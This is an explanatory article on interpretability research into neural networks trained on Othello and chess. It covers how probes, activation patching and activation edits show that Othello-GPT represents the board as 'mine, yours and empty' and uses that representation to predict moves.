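# Finding human-interpretable features in neural networks trained on Othello and chess

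## The games, the networks and the measurements

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what a neural network computes between its input and output. Since 2021, a good deal of this work has used board games. Researchers take a network trained on Othello or chess, record its activations (the numbers it computes at a given layer for a given input), and search them for things a person could name, such as which disc is on which square, whether a king is safe, or which move comes two turns later.

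The studies all test whether a network trained on a game holds anything a person would recognise, or only correlations between moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) took up this question in *Emergent World Representations* with language models in mind. Some critics hold that a system trained only to predict the next word relies on "surface statistics", a long list of correlations with no model of whatever produced the text. Others suspect that it builds a world model, an internal representation of the state of the thing that produces the data and of how that state changes. The dispute is hard to settle with ordinary text because nobody can write down the state of the world behind a sentence and check whether the network represents it. In a board game, a short program can replay the moves and print the exact position. Li and colleagues drew on a 2021 chess study by Toshniwal and colleagues,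 which had judged a network by its predicted moves alone. They chose Othello because its rules are simpler than those of chess but it still has far too many possible games to memorise.

### Othello and chess

The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* turn on one operation, flanking. Black and White share an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre, two of each colour, and Black moves first. A player puts a new disc on an empty square so that an unbroken line of opposing discs, horizontal, vertical or diagonal, lies between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. Every disc in that line then flips to the player's colour. A square where nothing would flip is illegal. Take five neighbouring squares in a row, and ignore the other lines that run through them:

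| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | empty | white | white | black | empty |
| If Black plays on square 1 | black | black | black | black | empty |
| If White plays on square 5 | empty | white | white | white | white |

Black cannot play on square 5, and White cannot play on square 1. One move may flip discs in several directions, but only along lines that start from the new disc. The flipped discs do not cause further flips. A player must make a legal move if one exists and otherwise forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither side can move, and the side with more discs wins.

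Discs never leave their squares, so occupancy is easy to compute: a square outside the centre is occupied exactly when it appears in the list of moves. Colour is harder because a disc can flip many times, and finding its present colour generally means replaying the game. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that, to find the legal moves, a player needs to know only which discs are "mine" and which are "yours". Swapping every colour on the board along with the player to move leaves the same squares legal. We can call a square's label as mine, yours or empty, from the side of the player to move, its relative colour.

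In chess, as in Othello, a move here means one turn by one player, although chess players often count a turn by each side as a single move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) includes a puzzle that illustrates three other chess terms. White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and the white rook then goes to h4 with checkmate. White's first move is a sacrifice, which means giving up a piece on purpose for something worth more. The puzzle is a mate in two because White mates on its second turn, the third move in the sequence. The full sequence of knight, pawn and rook moves is the principal variation, the best play for both sides from the given position.

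When a puzzle has only one winning line, researchers know the correct current move and the correct moves after it. If a network looks ahead, meaning it computes later moves in order to choose the current one, researchers know which moves to search for in its activations. Sacrifices make good test cases because a player who only counted pieces would reject them.

### Move predictors and engines

Othello-GPT, the network that Li and colleagues built, works like a small language model that treats each game as a sentence and each move as a word. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and it is trained to predict the next word. The input doesn't include the board, the disc colours or any indication that C4 is next to B4. If researchers find a representation of the board inside Othello-GPT, either the network or their measuring instrument must have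 computed it. The training also doesn't favour good play. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reuses a version trained on games of randomly chosen legal moves, for which any legal move is a good prediction.

Engines, the programs built to win, take the board position as input. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which contains a network with two outputs. The policy output gives each move a probability, and the value output estimates the result of the game. Because the network is given the board, the interesting findings are facts that are not explicit in the input, such as players' concepts and future moves. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021)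 defines a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Examples include "has both bishops", which is 1 if true and 0 if false, and a score for how freely one side's pieces can move. AlphaZero learned without any human games, so it cannot have copied such concepts from human play.

What it had instead was the rules and Monte Carlo tree search. From the current position the program plays out many simulated lines, and at each step it favours moves that the policy rates highly, that have led to good values so far, and that it has visited seldom. It then chooses its actual move according to how often the simulations visited each option. The program plays whole games against itself in this way, starting from random weights, and training pulls the network towards the results by minimising

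*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

where *z* is the final result of the game and *v* the predicted one, **π** holds the move probabilities that the search arrived at and **p** those of the policy, and the last term keeps the weights *θ* small. The middle term matters most for interpretability. It trains the policy to give in one pass the answer that a search reached after many simulations (800 a move in the runs of McGrath and colleagues). That is a reason to suspect some look-ahead inside the network, though a large stock of good rules of thumb might earn the same low loss.

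Much of the engine's strength also comes from the network. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a conventional engine, while examining about 80 thousand chess positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

Leela Chess Zero is an engine with the same design. Its network, called Leela for short, learned from searches that an earlier model had guided. Interpretability researchers mostly switch the search off and study what a single forward pass computes. A single pass is already enough for strong play. Jenner and colleagues cite a bot on the chess site Lichess that plays from a Leela policy alone and has reached ratings above 2600, well beyond most amateurs though short of the best players. The original network also takes earlier positions as input. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to work without them, so that they could alter a board without inventing a history for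 it.

| | Othello-GPT | AlphaZero's network | Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | the moves so far | the current board and the seven before it | the current board |
| Type | transformer, 8 layers with 8 attention heads each | convolutional network, 20 blocks | transformer, 15 layers with 24 attention heads each |
| Size of a layer's output | 512 numbers per move | 16,384 numbers for the board | 768 numbers per square |
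| Output | probabilities for the next move | move probabilities and expected result | move probabilities and chances of win, draw and loss |
| Training target | the next move in the game | the search's visit counts and the result of the game | the search's visit counts and the result of the game |

### Layers, heads and the residual stream

A transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, turns each item of its input into a vector. In Othello-GPT an item is a move, and in Leela it is a square. Every layer reads from these vectors and adds to them, and the running total for each item is called the residual stream.

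Attention heads carry information between positions. For each position a head computes weights over the positions it can draw on, takes a weighted sum of what it reads there, and adds the result to the stream. Heads in Othello-GPT can draw only on the current move and earlier ones, while heads in Leela draw on all 64 squares. After the heads comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, and each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a simple non-linear function and writes the outcome back. In the notation of Nanda and colleagues, slightly simplified, layer *l* does this:

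*x*ᵐⁱᵈ = *x*ˡ + (sum of the outputs of all heads on *x*ˡ)

*x*ˡ⁺¹ = *x*ᵐⁱᵈ + MLP(*x*ᵐⁱᵈ)

Each step in Othello-GPT only adds to the stream, so the stream at any point is the sum of everything earlier parts added, and researchers can work out how much a single head or neuron contributed. An output stage converts the last vector into one raw score (a logit) per move, then turns the scores into probabilities. Leela computes a move's score from only two of its 64 final vectors, those of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

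AlphaZero uses a convolutional network rather than a transformer. Each filter combines a three-by-three patch of squares, so information spreads across the board over successive layers. Like a transformer's, each block adds its output to its input, but it then sets negative sums to zero, so the result is no longer a simple sum of the blocks' contributions.

Papers number layers differently, so the same number in two papers may not refer to the same place in a network. Li and colleagues label the outputs of Othello-GPT's eight layers 1 to 8, while Nanda and colleagues label their eight columns for the same network 0 to 7. McGrath and colleagues call AlphaZero's input layer 0 and its blocks 1 to 20. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) starts its labels for Leela with "Input", continues from L0 to L13 and calls the complete network "Full".

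### The tools

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen fact, such as what is on square C4, from a network's activations. A linear probe chooses a class directly from weighted sums of the activations, whereas a non-linear probe first passes them through a small network of its own. If the probe does well on positions outside its training set, the activations contain the information.

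A probe measures how easy the network has made a fact to read, not just whether the information is present. The list of moves determines the Othello board, and the chess board determines every concept defined on it. McGrath and colleagues point out that no layer can add information to its input. A layer can lose information or rearrange it, and rearranging it can change how easy it is to read. An encrypted photograph, for example, contains everything the original did, but nobody can make out the picture. A powerful enough probe might work out the board by itself, in which case researchers would learn nothing about the network from its success. To guard against this, they keep probes simple and compare the results with those of the same probe trained on the raw input or on a copy of the network with random weights. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) places each score between a floor and a ceiling.

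Nanda and colleagues and McGrath and colleagues both warn that a probe establishes only a correlation, so the network may not use the information the probe finds. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, in which researchers change activations during a run and observe how the output changes. Suppose they alter Othello-GPT's activations until the probe detects a black disc instead of a white one. If the predicted moves then fit the altered board, the network uses that representation.

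An ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer replacing the contribution with its average over many inputs, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. If the output gets worse, the component was doing something useful, but the ablation alone does not show what.

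Activation patching is more selective. Researchers run the network on one input and save its activations. They then run it on a slightly different input, replace one activation with the saved one, and see how the output changes. Only the difference between the two inputs can produce an effect. Jenner and colleagues pair each puzzle with a copy that differs slightly, for instance by one missing pawn, and patch the activation for a single square and layer at a time. Repeating this across the network maps where it uses the information that differs between the two positions.

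The direction of the patch affects what it can show. Copying activations from the altered input into the original run shows which are necessary for the right answer, and copying the other way shows which are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that depends on components A and B. If C needs both, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring A alone doesn't fix it while B is still wrong. If C needs only one of them, corrupting A has no effect because B is enough, and a researcher who tried only that would wrongly conclude that A does not matter. Real networks do have backup components, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these made up for about 70 per cent of what an ablation had removed.

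With the logit lens, researchers pass a middle layer's activations through the network's output stage to see which move they would produce. *PatchLens* (2026) distinguishes the lens, which reads the internal state, from patching, which intervenes on it. The lens can therefore show when an answer appears but not what caused it. Leela needs an adapted version because it rescales the residual stream after every addition, so a middle layer's activations do not fit the output stage directly. Sandmann and colleagues set the contributions of all later layers to zero and keep the rescaling steps.

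A probe can find only what somebody thought to label, but a sparse autoencoder learns a large list of features without human labels and rewrites activations as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then look at the positions in which each feature is active and try to say what it stands for. To confirm a candidate, such as a feature that seems to mean "this corner is mine", they still have to check it against the real board and intervene on it to show that the network uses it. Heimersheim and Nanda include such features among the things one can patch.

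## Reading the board from Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues checked that Othello-GPT follows the rules before they looked for a representation of the board inside it. They trained one version of the network on 20 million generated games of random legal moves and tested it on almost 3.8 million more. They trained the other on championship games, gathering 140,526 from two websites and setting aside a fifth for testing. The championship games contain much better play, but the random set has nearly 180 times as many training games. According to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), the network has 25.3 million parameters.

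When the training moves are random, a network predicts best by spreading its probability evenly over the legal ones. Othello-GPT comes close to this. Nanda (2023), in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, looked at a few games and found nearly equal log probabilities for all the legal moves, around −2 (roughly 14 per cent each), compared with about −11 (roughly 0.002 per cent) for each illegal move.

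Li and colleagues counted an error whenever the network's most probable move was illegal. On games outside the training set, the error rate was 0.01 per cent for the version trained on random games, 5.17 per cent for the one trained on championship games, and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. This measure is lenient because it checks only the top move. Cao and colleagues instead added up the probability that the version trained on random games gave to all the illegal moves at each turn in 1,000 games. The total grew as the games went on, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58.

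A network might also pass such a test by memorizing transcripts. Black has four possible opening moves (C5, D6, E3 and F4), so Li and colleagues generated a new set of 20 million random games in which none opened with C5, which removes a quarter of the game tree. A network trained on this set still had an error rate of 0.02 per cent on sequences it had never received. Some of the boards in those test games can also arise from the other openings through a different order of moves, but the network receives only the moves, and those sequences were new.

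So Othello-GPT had not simply memorised games. But its predictions alone could not show whether it represented the board or used shortcuts that led directly from past moves to likely next moves.

### The linear and two-layer probes

Li and colleagues therefore trained probes on the activations. Write *x* for the 512 numbers that the network holds at the latest move after a given layer. For each square, the linear probe computes

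*p* = softmax(*Wx*)

where *W* is a table of learned weights that turns the 512 numbers into three scores, for black, white and empty, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The two-layer probe has an extra step:

*p* = softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*))

Here *W*₂ produces a set of intermediate numbers, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and *W*₁ turns the result into three scores. The ReLU makes this probe non-linear, because without it the two tables of weights could be multiplied into one. Each of Li and colleagues' examples pairs an activation vector with the true state of a square. They trained both kinds of probe on 80 per cent of the examples and measured errors on the other 20 per cent.

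A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 53 per cent of the time. Beating that error rate isn't enough to show that training taught Othello-GPT to represent the board, because even an untrained network preserves some information about the moves, which a probe can partly decode. Li and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across the eight layers, in per cent.

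| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7 to 28.9 | 25.4 to 26.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 to 24.3 | 9.4 to 12.8 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 to 23.1 | 1.7 to 11.3 |

A linear probe does only slightly better on the trained networks than on the random network. Its error never falls below 20 per cent, an improvement of about six points. A two-layer probe cuts the error to 1.7 per cent on the network trained on random games, but the extra layer barely helps on the random network. This means that the probe cannot work out the board on its own from scrambled moves, and must be using something the trained network learned.

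The error also varies by layer. For the network trained on random games, it falls from 11.3 per cent after the first layer to 1.7 per cent after the seventh, then rises to 4.6 per cent after the last. One would expect this if the network builds up the board gradually and then shifts to producing a move. Li and colleagues also sorted the squares by how long each had been in its current state. Probes of moderate size were most accurate on squares that had changed some moves ago, and less accurate on those that had changed very recently or very long ago. The researchers took this as a sign that the network takes time to register a change and later partly loses it.

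They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board and that the representation is "nonlinear in an essential way". The second claim mattered well beyond Othello because many interpretability researchers work on the assumption that networks store features as directions in activation space, so that a weighted sum is enough to read a feature and adding a vector is enough to change it. A board that only a non-linear probe could read would have been a clear counterexample. According to Nanda's write-up, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted that the probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, expected the representation to be truly non-linear.

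### Mine and yours

Nanda found the answer by studying a single neuron. He took a 30-move game, changed only the last move so that one square went from legal to illegal, and patched activations between the two versions. Copying the activation of one neuron in layer 5 from the original run into the altered one recovered about 75 per cent of the difference in that square's score. He then looked at the positions in which this neuron was most active. On odd-numbered moves it responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on the next square along the diagonal, and on even-numbered moves it responded to the same pair with the colours swapped. In both cases, the neuron was responding to an opponent's disc followed by a disc belonging to the player to move.

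Nanda guessed that the model might represent the whole board the same way. He trained one linear probe on the moves where Black was to play and another on the moves where White was. Both were nearly perfect. Each also worked fairly well on the other player's moves once he swapped its answers for black and white, though less well in the corners. The two probes had learned almost exactly opposite directions.

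Nanda and colleagues then trained a single linear probe on all moves, using relative colour as the label, and tested it on 1,000 held-out games. The figures below are percentage accuracies, with layers numbered from 0 as in their paper.

| Probe and labels | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Two-layer, black/white/empty | 63.4 | 96.3 | 98.7 |
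| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9 | 98.3 | 99.6 |

With the right labels, the simpler probe is more accurate than the more powerful one at every layer. For comparison, always guessing a square's most common state at that point in the game is 61.8 per cent accurate. Nanda and colleagues also report that a linear probe on a random network is at most 37 per cent accurate, but this is a poor baseline because always answering "empty" should be right about 47 per cent of the time.

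The labels matter so much because absolute colour combines two separate facts, the relative colour of the disc and whose turn it is. Write *m* = 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and *t* = 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. There are four cases:

| Player to move | Relative colour | *t* | *m* | Actual colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | 1 | 1 | black |
| Black | yours | 1 | −1 | white |
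| White | mine | −1 | 1 | white |
| White | yours | −1 | −1 | black |

The disc is black when *t* and *m* agree and white when they differ. This is an exclusive-or, which no weighted sum can compute. Suppose a linear probe calculates *am* + *bt* + *c* and classifies the disc as black when the total is positive. To get both black cases right, it needs *a* + *b* + *c* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0, which add up to *c* > 0. To get both white cases right, it needs *a* − *b* + *c* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0, which add up to *c* < 0. No choice of weights meets all four conditions. A linear probe for black and white could therefore succeed only if the network had stored absolute colour separately, and the poor scores suggest that it had not.

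A two-layer probe can get around the problem with only two intermediate numbers. ReLU(*m* + *t*) is 2 when both are 1, and ReLU(−*m* − *t*) is 2 when both are −1, so their sum is 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. Nanda speculated that Li's probes had learned something similar, but he did not analyze one to check. His separate probes for Black's and White's moves avoid the problem because *t* is constant within each set.

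The same reasoning roughly predicts how badly the linear black-and-white probe should do. The following calculation is a reconstruction and comes from neither paper. After *k* moves, 4 + *k* squares hold a disc. Othello-GPT predicts a move after each of the first 59 moves, so on average 34 of the 64 squares hold a disc and 30 are empty. Occupancy is easy to read from the moves, so assume that the probe identifies every empty square and picks black or white at random for the rest. Its accuracy is then

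30/64 + ½ × 34/64 = 47/64 ≈ 73.4 per cent

Nanda and colleagues measured an accuracy of 75.0 per cent, slightly higher than a probe would reach if it had to guess each disc's colour at random. This is expected, because who placed a disc gives some information about its colour: a disc that Black placed starts out black, and some discs never flip. Li and colleagues' linear probes reached 79.6 per cent in the best layer, and it is unclear why the two papers' results differ.

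*How High Is 0.6?* uses a baseline predictor that has only the record of which discs the players placed where, without any flips. This is a stricter test than a random network, which scrambles that record and so makes it harder to use. On black and white labels, the placement record scores 0.768 and a probe on Othello-GPT's activations scores 0.745, so the activations give this probe no information beyond what the input already provides. On relative labels, the placement record scores 0.808 and the activations 0.986. The moves determine the board completely, so the maximum score is 1, and the activations close about 93 per cent of the gap between the placement record and that maximum. The gap comes from the effect of the flips, which the placement record leaves out.

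### One set of directions with a shared structure

The relative-colour probe has three directions for each square, or 192 in all. Only two per square carry information, because adding the same amount to all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. The first can separate empty squares from occupied ones, and the second can separate the current player's pieces from the opponent's. If all 128 of these directions were independent, the board would take up 128 of the residual stream's 512 dimensions, which Nanda considers a large share of the network's capacity.

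The network might also hold more than one copy of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested this by training a linear probe on the activations after layer 5. The probe reached 99.4 per cent accuracy on 10,000 new games. The researchers then removed the probe's two directions for each square from the activations and trained a second probe on what remained. The second probe scored 33 per cent, the same as picking one of the three labels at random. This counts strongly against a second linear copy, though a linear probe could not have found a nonlinear one.

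A list of 192 directions still treats "C4 is mine" and "C5 is mine" as unrelated facts. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether the directions are built from common parts. They borrowed a scheme that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 for storing structured information in a network's activations. Each square *s* has a vector **r**ₛ, and each of the three states (mine, yours and empty) has a vector **f**. To record what stands on a square, one multiplies each entry of its square vector by each entry of the state vector, which gives a small table of numbers. Adding up the tables for all 64 squares gives the binding matrix:

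**B** = Σₛ **r**ₛ **f**ᵧ₍ₛ₎ᵀ

where *y*(*s*) is the state of square *s*. The probe learns the square vectors, the state vectors and a linear map that produces **B** from the network's activations. To score the claim that square *s* is in state *c*, it computes

score(*s*, *c*) = **r**ₛᵀ **B** **f**_c

If the square vectors all had length one and were at right angles to each other, multiplying **B** by the vector for C4 would cancel the other 63 terms and leave only the state vector for C4. With fewer dimensions than squares, the square vectors cannot all be at right angles, so the other squares interfere a little, and training has to find vectors that keep this interference harmless.

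When the square vectors have 64 dimensions, the new probe is only another way of writing the linear probe, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Each square can have its own dimension, and the products reproduce the linear probe's directions almost exactly. Compressed probes are more informative. With 52 dimensions for squares and 2 for states, the new probe still reaches 99 per cent accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe. In a similar probe with 56 dimensions for squares, the directions also stayed close to those the linear probe had learned independently.

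Part of this saving might come from redundancy among the 192 directions. To check, Lee and colleagues compressed the linear probe with singular value decomposition, a standard method that keeps the most important combinations of directions and assumes nothing about squares or colours. With about as many parameters as the new probe, the compressed version reached only 85 per cent. To reach 99 per cent, it needed 50 per cent more parameters than the new probe. The division into squares and states therefore captures a regularity that general-purpose compression misses.

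The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. Li and colleagues had already plotted their probes' weights and seen neighbouring squares form a rough grid, but probes on a random network gave a jumbled grid too. The pattern could have come partly from the games, since neighbouring squares tend to fill and flip together. Lee and colleagues used two controls. In one, they trained the new probe on boards whose squares had independent random colours. In the other, they kept realistic boards but replaced Othello-GPT's activations with sums of random vectors, one for each combination of square and state. They measured how well the distance between two squares in rows and columns predicts the similarity of their vectors. Distance explained 54 per cent of the variation in similarity for Othello-GPT, 24 per cent with random vectors on realistic boards, and 3 per cent on random boards. So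 the games and the probe's design account for some of the geometry. The rest seems to come from the network, which had to learn which squares are adjacent from lists of moves.

It is less clear whether the network itself uses these parts. Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT multiplies square vectors by state vectors, or that it keeps squares and colours in separate regions of its activations. Many factorisations give the same scores, and the method works only if the researcher already knows to look for squares and colours. Edits made with these probes change the predicted moves as intended, but so do edits made with the ordinary linear directions.

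### How a probe misleads

A researcher who had trained only linear probes for black and white would have concluded that Othello-GPT barely represents the board. It does represent the board, but no amount of extra data would have revealed this to a linear probe with those labels. A failed probe therefore shows only that one particular labelling is not available in one particular form. Nobody can try every labelling, and the obvious one may not suit the network. For example, black and white are natural labels for a person watching a game, but not for a network that predicts moves for both sides.

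Nanda and colleagues point out that whether a representation is linear depends on what one calls the feature. For example, a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects might have a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between them. Someone looking for distance would call this representation non-linear, while someone who knew that Newton's law uses the squared distance would call it linear.

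Powerful probes bring the opposite risk, because they may compute the answer themselves. The random network gave good evidence that Li and colleagues' two-layer probes were not computing the whole board from the moves. But if Nanda's explanation is right, the network did not store absolute colour directly, and the probes computed it by combining relative colour with whose turn it was.

The random-network comparison could not have revealed this. A random network has no usable relative colour for the probe to combine with other information, so the probe fails there and succeeds on the trained network, just as it would if training had produced absolute colour itself. A large gap between the two networks is evidence that training created something relevant to the label, but the network may not represent the label itself.

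A linear probe is less prone to this mistake because it can only compute weighted sums of its inputs. The placement baseline, which doesn't use the network's activations, reaches only 0.808 on relative colour. This suggests that the network had already done most of the flip tracking before the probe read its activations.

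## Editing the board inside Othello-GPT

A network may represent the board in a way that a probe can read, yet not use that representation to predict moves. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, a linear probe read relative colour with about 90 per cent accuracy from one-layer versions of Othello-GPT. But when the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves did not change to match. Even the smallest of these networks chose a legal move about 95 per cent of the time, so it must have found legal moves without relying on the board the probe read.

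An edit, meaning an intervention that changes the board the probe reads, tests for this. Take four squares in a row, labelled from the side of the player to move:

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Does this row make square 4 legal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | mine | yours | yours | empty | yes |
| After the edit | mine | yours | mine | empty | no |

Before the edit, a new disc on square 4 would flank both opposing discs. After the edit, the disc next to square 4 already belongs to the player about to move, so a move there flips nothing in this row and is illegal unless another line allows it. The network still receives the same list of past moves, according to which square 4 is legal. A network that predicted next moves directly from past moves would keep predicting square 4, whereas one that uses its representation of the board should stop predicting it.

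### Two ways to change a disc

Li and colleagues edit through their two-layer probe. In training, gradient descent adjusts a probe's weights until its answers fit the activations. Here they keep the weights fixed and adjust the activations until the probe gives the answer they want:

*x*′ = *x* − *α* ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B*′)/∂*x*

As before, *x* stands for the activations at the latest move and *p* for the probe's output, while *B*′ is the desired board. The loss *L* is high when the probe gives the desired state a low probability. The derivative measures how the loss responds to a small change in each of the 512 numbers, and *α* sets the size of the step. To turn E6 from white to black, the procedure is:

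1. Run the network up to a chosen layer and take the vector at the latest move.
2. Apply the formula repeatedly until the probe reads black on E6.
3. Put the changed vector back and run the next layer.
4. Edit that layer's output in the same way, and continue through the last layer, which leads to the predictions.

The edit is repeated in later layers because the network tends to undo an edit made to only one layer. Each edit changes only the activations at the latest position, while attention heads in later layers still draw on earlier positions, whose activations describe the game as it was actually played. These heads can restore the old colour. In one game, Li and colleagues changed the colour of C4 after the fifth layer, but after the sixth the probe read its original colour again. When they repeated the edit in later layers, the network stopped reversing it.

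Nanda and colleagues replace the gradient descent with a single addition:

*x*′ = *x* + *α***w**

Here **w** is the linear probe's direction for the chosen square and its new state. They flip an opposing disc on E6 by adding the direction for "E6 is mine" to the residual stream at every layer, and erase it by adding the direction for "E6 is empty" instead. The predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that later layers may still use information that earlier layers wrote before the edit, or that other components may compensate for the change, as backup components do after an ablation.

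Lee and colleagues divide the direction by its length before adding it, so *α* alone sets the strength of the edit. Since the edit is only addition, they can change several squares at once by adding several vectors.

### How well the predictions follow

Li et al. and Nanda et al. score their edits the same way. They compare the *N* legal moves on the edited board with the network's *N* most probable moves. Each predicted move that is illegal counts as an error (a false positive), as does each legal move missing from the predictions (a false negative). For comparison, they also score the network's unedited predictions against the edited board. The table gives the average number of errors per case.

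| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient descent | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 | not tested |
| Flip a disc, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 | not tested |
| Flip a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Both lists have *N* entries, so every false positive comes with a false negative. An average of 0.12 errors over 1,000 cases means 120 errors, or 60 wrong moves, so at least 94 per cent of the cases had no errors.

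Vector addition does as well as gradient descent on flips and better on erasures, even though it can only push along one fixed direction, while gradient descent can change all 512 numbers in any way that produces the desired probe output. This is good evidence that the network itself uses the directions Nanda and colleagues found.

The edits also work late in the game, when few squares remain empty and cruder rules might be enough. On 1,000 positions after move 30, Nanda and colleagues reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. They had less success with a related feature, whether the latest move flipped a disc, and subtracting its direction reduced the average only from 1.69 to 0.49.

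### Boards that no game can reach

Li and colleagues found slightly fewer errors on the unreachable boards in the table than on the reachable ones. Legal play cannot produce an unreachable board, so the network never saw one in training and could not have memorized moves for it. This rules out the explanation that an edit pushes the activations towards a position common in training and the network then produces the moves it learned for that position.

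Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, repeated the comparison on a newly trained network. They flipped one disc 20 moves into each of 1,000 games and searched exhaustively for a legal game that reached the resulting board. The search found one for 441 boards, ruled one out for 555, and left four undecided. They scored the network's predictions only on squares whose legality the edit should change, from −1 when the predictions fit the original board to +1 when they fit the edited one. A single vector edit scored +0.79 on reachable boards and +0.84 on unreachable ones, and gradient descent scored +0.84 and +0.82 respectively.

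The test is a little easier than it sounds, because whether a move is legal depends on separate lines of squares, and each line on an impossible board may have appeared often in training. The results still show that the network can combine familiar lines into a board that was not in its training data, which it could not do if it had only memorized positions.

### Latent saliency maps

Li and colleagues also use edits to find which discs a prediction depends on. They choose a move, flip one disc at a time in the activations, and record how far the move's probability falls. They then colour each square by the size of the fall and call the result a latent saliency map.

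The maps for the network trained on random games mostly highlight the discs that make the move legal. Those for the network trained on championship games also highlight many other squares, as one would expect if that network had learned something about which legal moves strong players prefer.

A disc can be relevant to a move and still have a low value on such a map. In the row at the start of this section, changing square 3 to mine makes square 4 illegal, but changing square 2 to mine leaves the sequence "mine, yours, empty", so the move stays legal. The map would therefore show a high value for square 3 and a low one for square 2, even though the move flips both. If a move flips discs along two lines, changing a disc in one may also have little effect because the other line still makes the move legal.

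### Choosing the layers

Li and colleagues got their best results by editing layer 4 and every layer after it. If they started earlier, they disturbed layers that did not yet represent the board reliably. If they started near the end, the probe decoded the new board, but too few layers remained for the network to compute the legal moves.

A single edit can succeed if it comes at the right depth. Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, flipped two discs with one edit at layer 4 and, after a little tuning, got almost exactly the right predictions. Brodjian and colleagues measured the effect of depth by training a small network to turn a board into a set of activations, the reverse of what a probe does. They overwrote the residual stream with its output after one layer at a time. The table compares the effect on the predictions with how well a two-layer probe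 reads the board at the same depth, where 1 is perfect.

| After layer | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's score | 0.927 | 0.952 | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.975 | 0.976 |
| Effect of the edit (−1 to +1) | +0.26 | +0.57 | +0.81 | +0.39 | +0.22 | +0.16 |

The probe improves up to the last layer, but the edit works best after layer 5 and loses most of its effect in later layers. Layers 4 and 5 were the only ones after which overwriting made the predictions as a whole fit the new board better than no edit did. In roughly 28,000 trials, Baldwin overwrote the activations with boards from other games and also found these two layers best. The eight-layer network in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* fits this pattern, since edits to its last two layers had no effect although the probe was near its best there.

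Brodjian and colleagues explain the pattern by a change in what the layers do. They blocked attention heads from using earlier moves, starting at different layers. Starting at layer 7 raised the network's prediction loss, normally about 2.03, by only 0.013, whereas starting at layer 5 or earlier raised it by more than 0.258. By about the end of layer 5, the network has collected most of the information it needs from the game so far. An edit to the board before that point conflicts with the board the heads are still assembling, while a later edit comes after the network has begun to compute the moves.

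These single edits also help to address a concern about editing many layers. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of networks trained on several versions of the rules, notes that editing every layer gives the strongest effect but "may over-intervene". An edit close to the output could change the scores of moves directly, without any later layer working out what the new board allows. When one edit after layer 4 or 5 is enough, at least three layers of ordinary computation follow it before the prediction.

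### Choosing the strength

The strength of an edit also needs tuning. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) edited a network trained on chess games, setting the length of the added vector as a multiple of the length of the normalised activations. A multiple of 0.5 worked well, smaller ones had little effect, and those above 5 produced nonsense. The best strength may also change during a game. In *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, Davis and Sukthankar (2025) report that the strength should fall exponentially as the list of moves grows.

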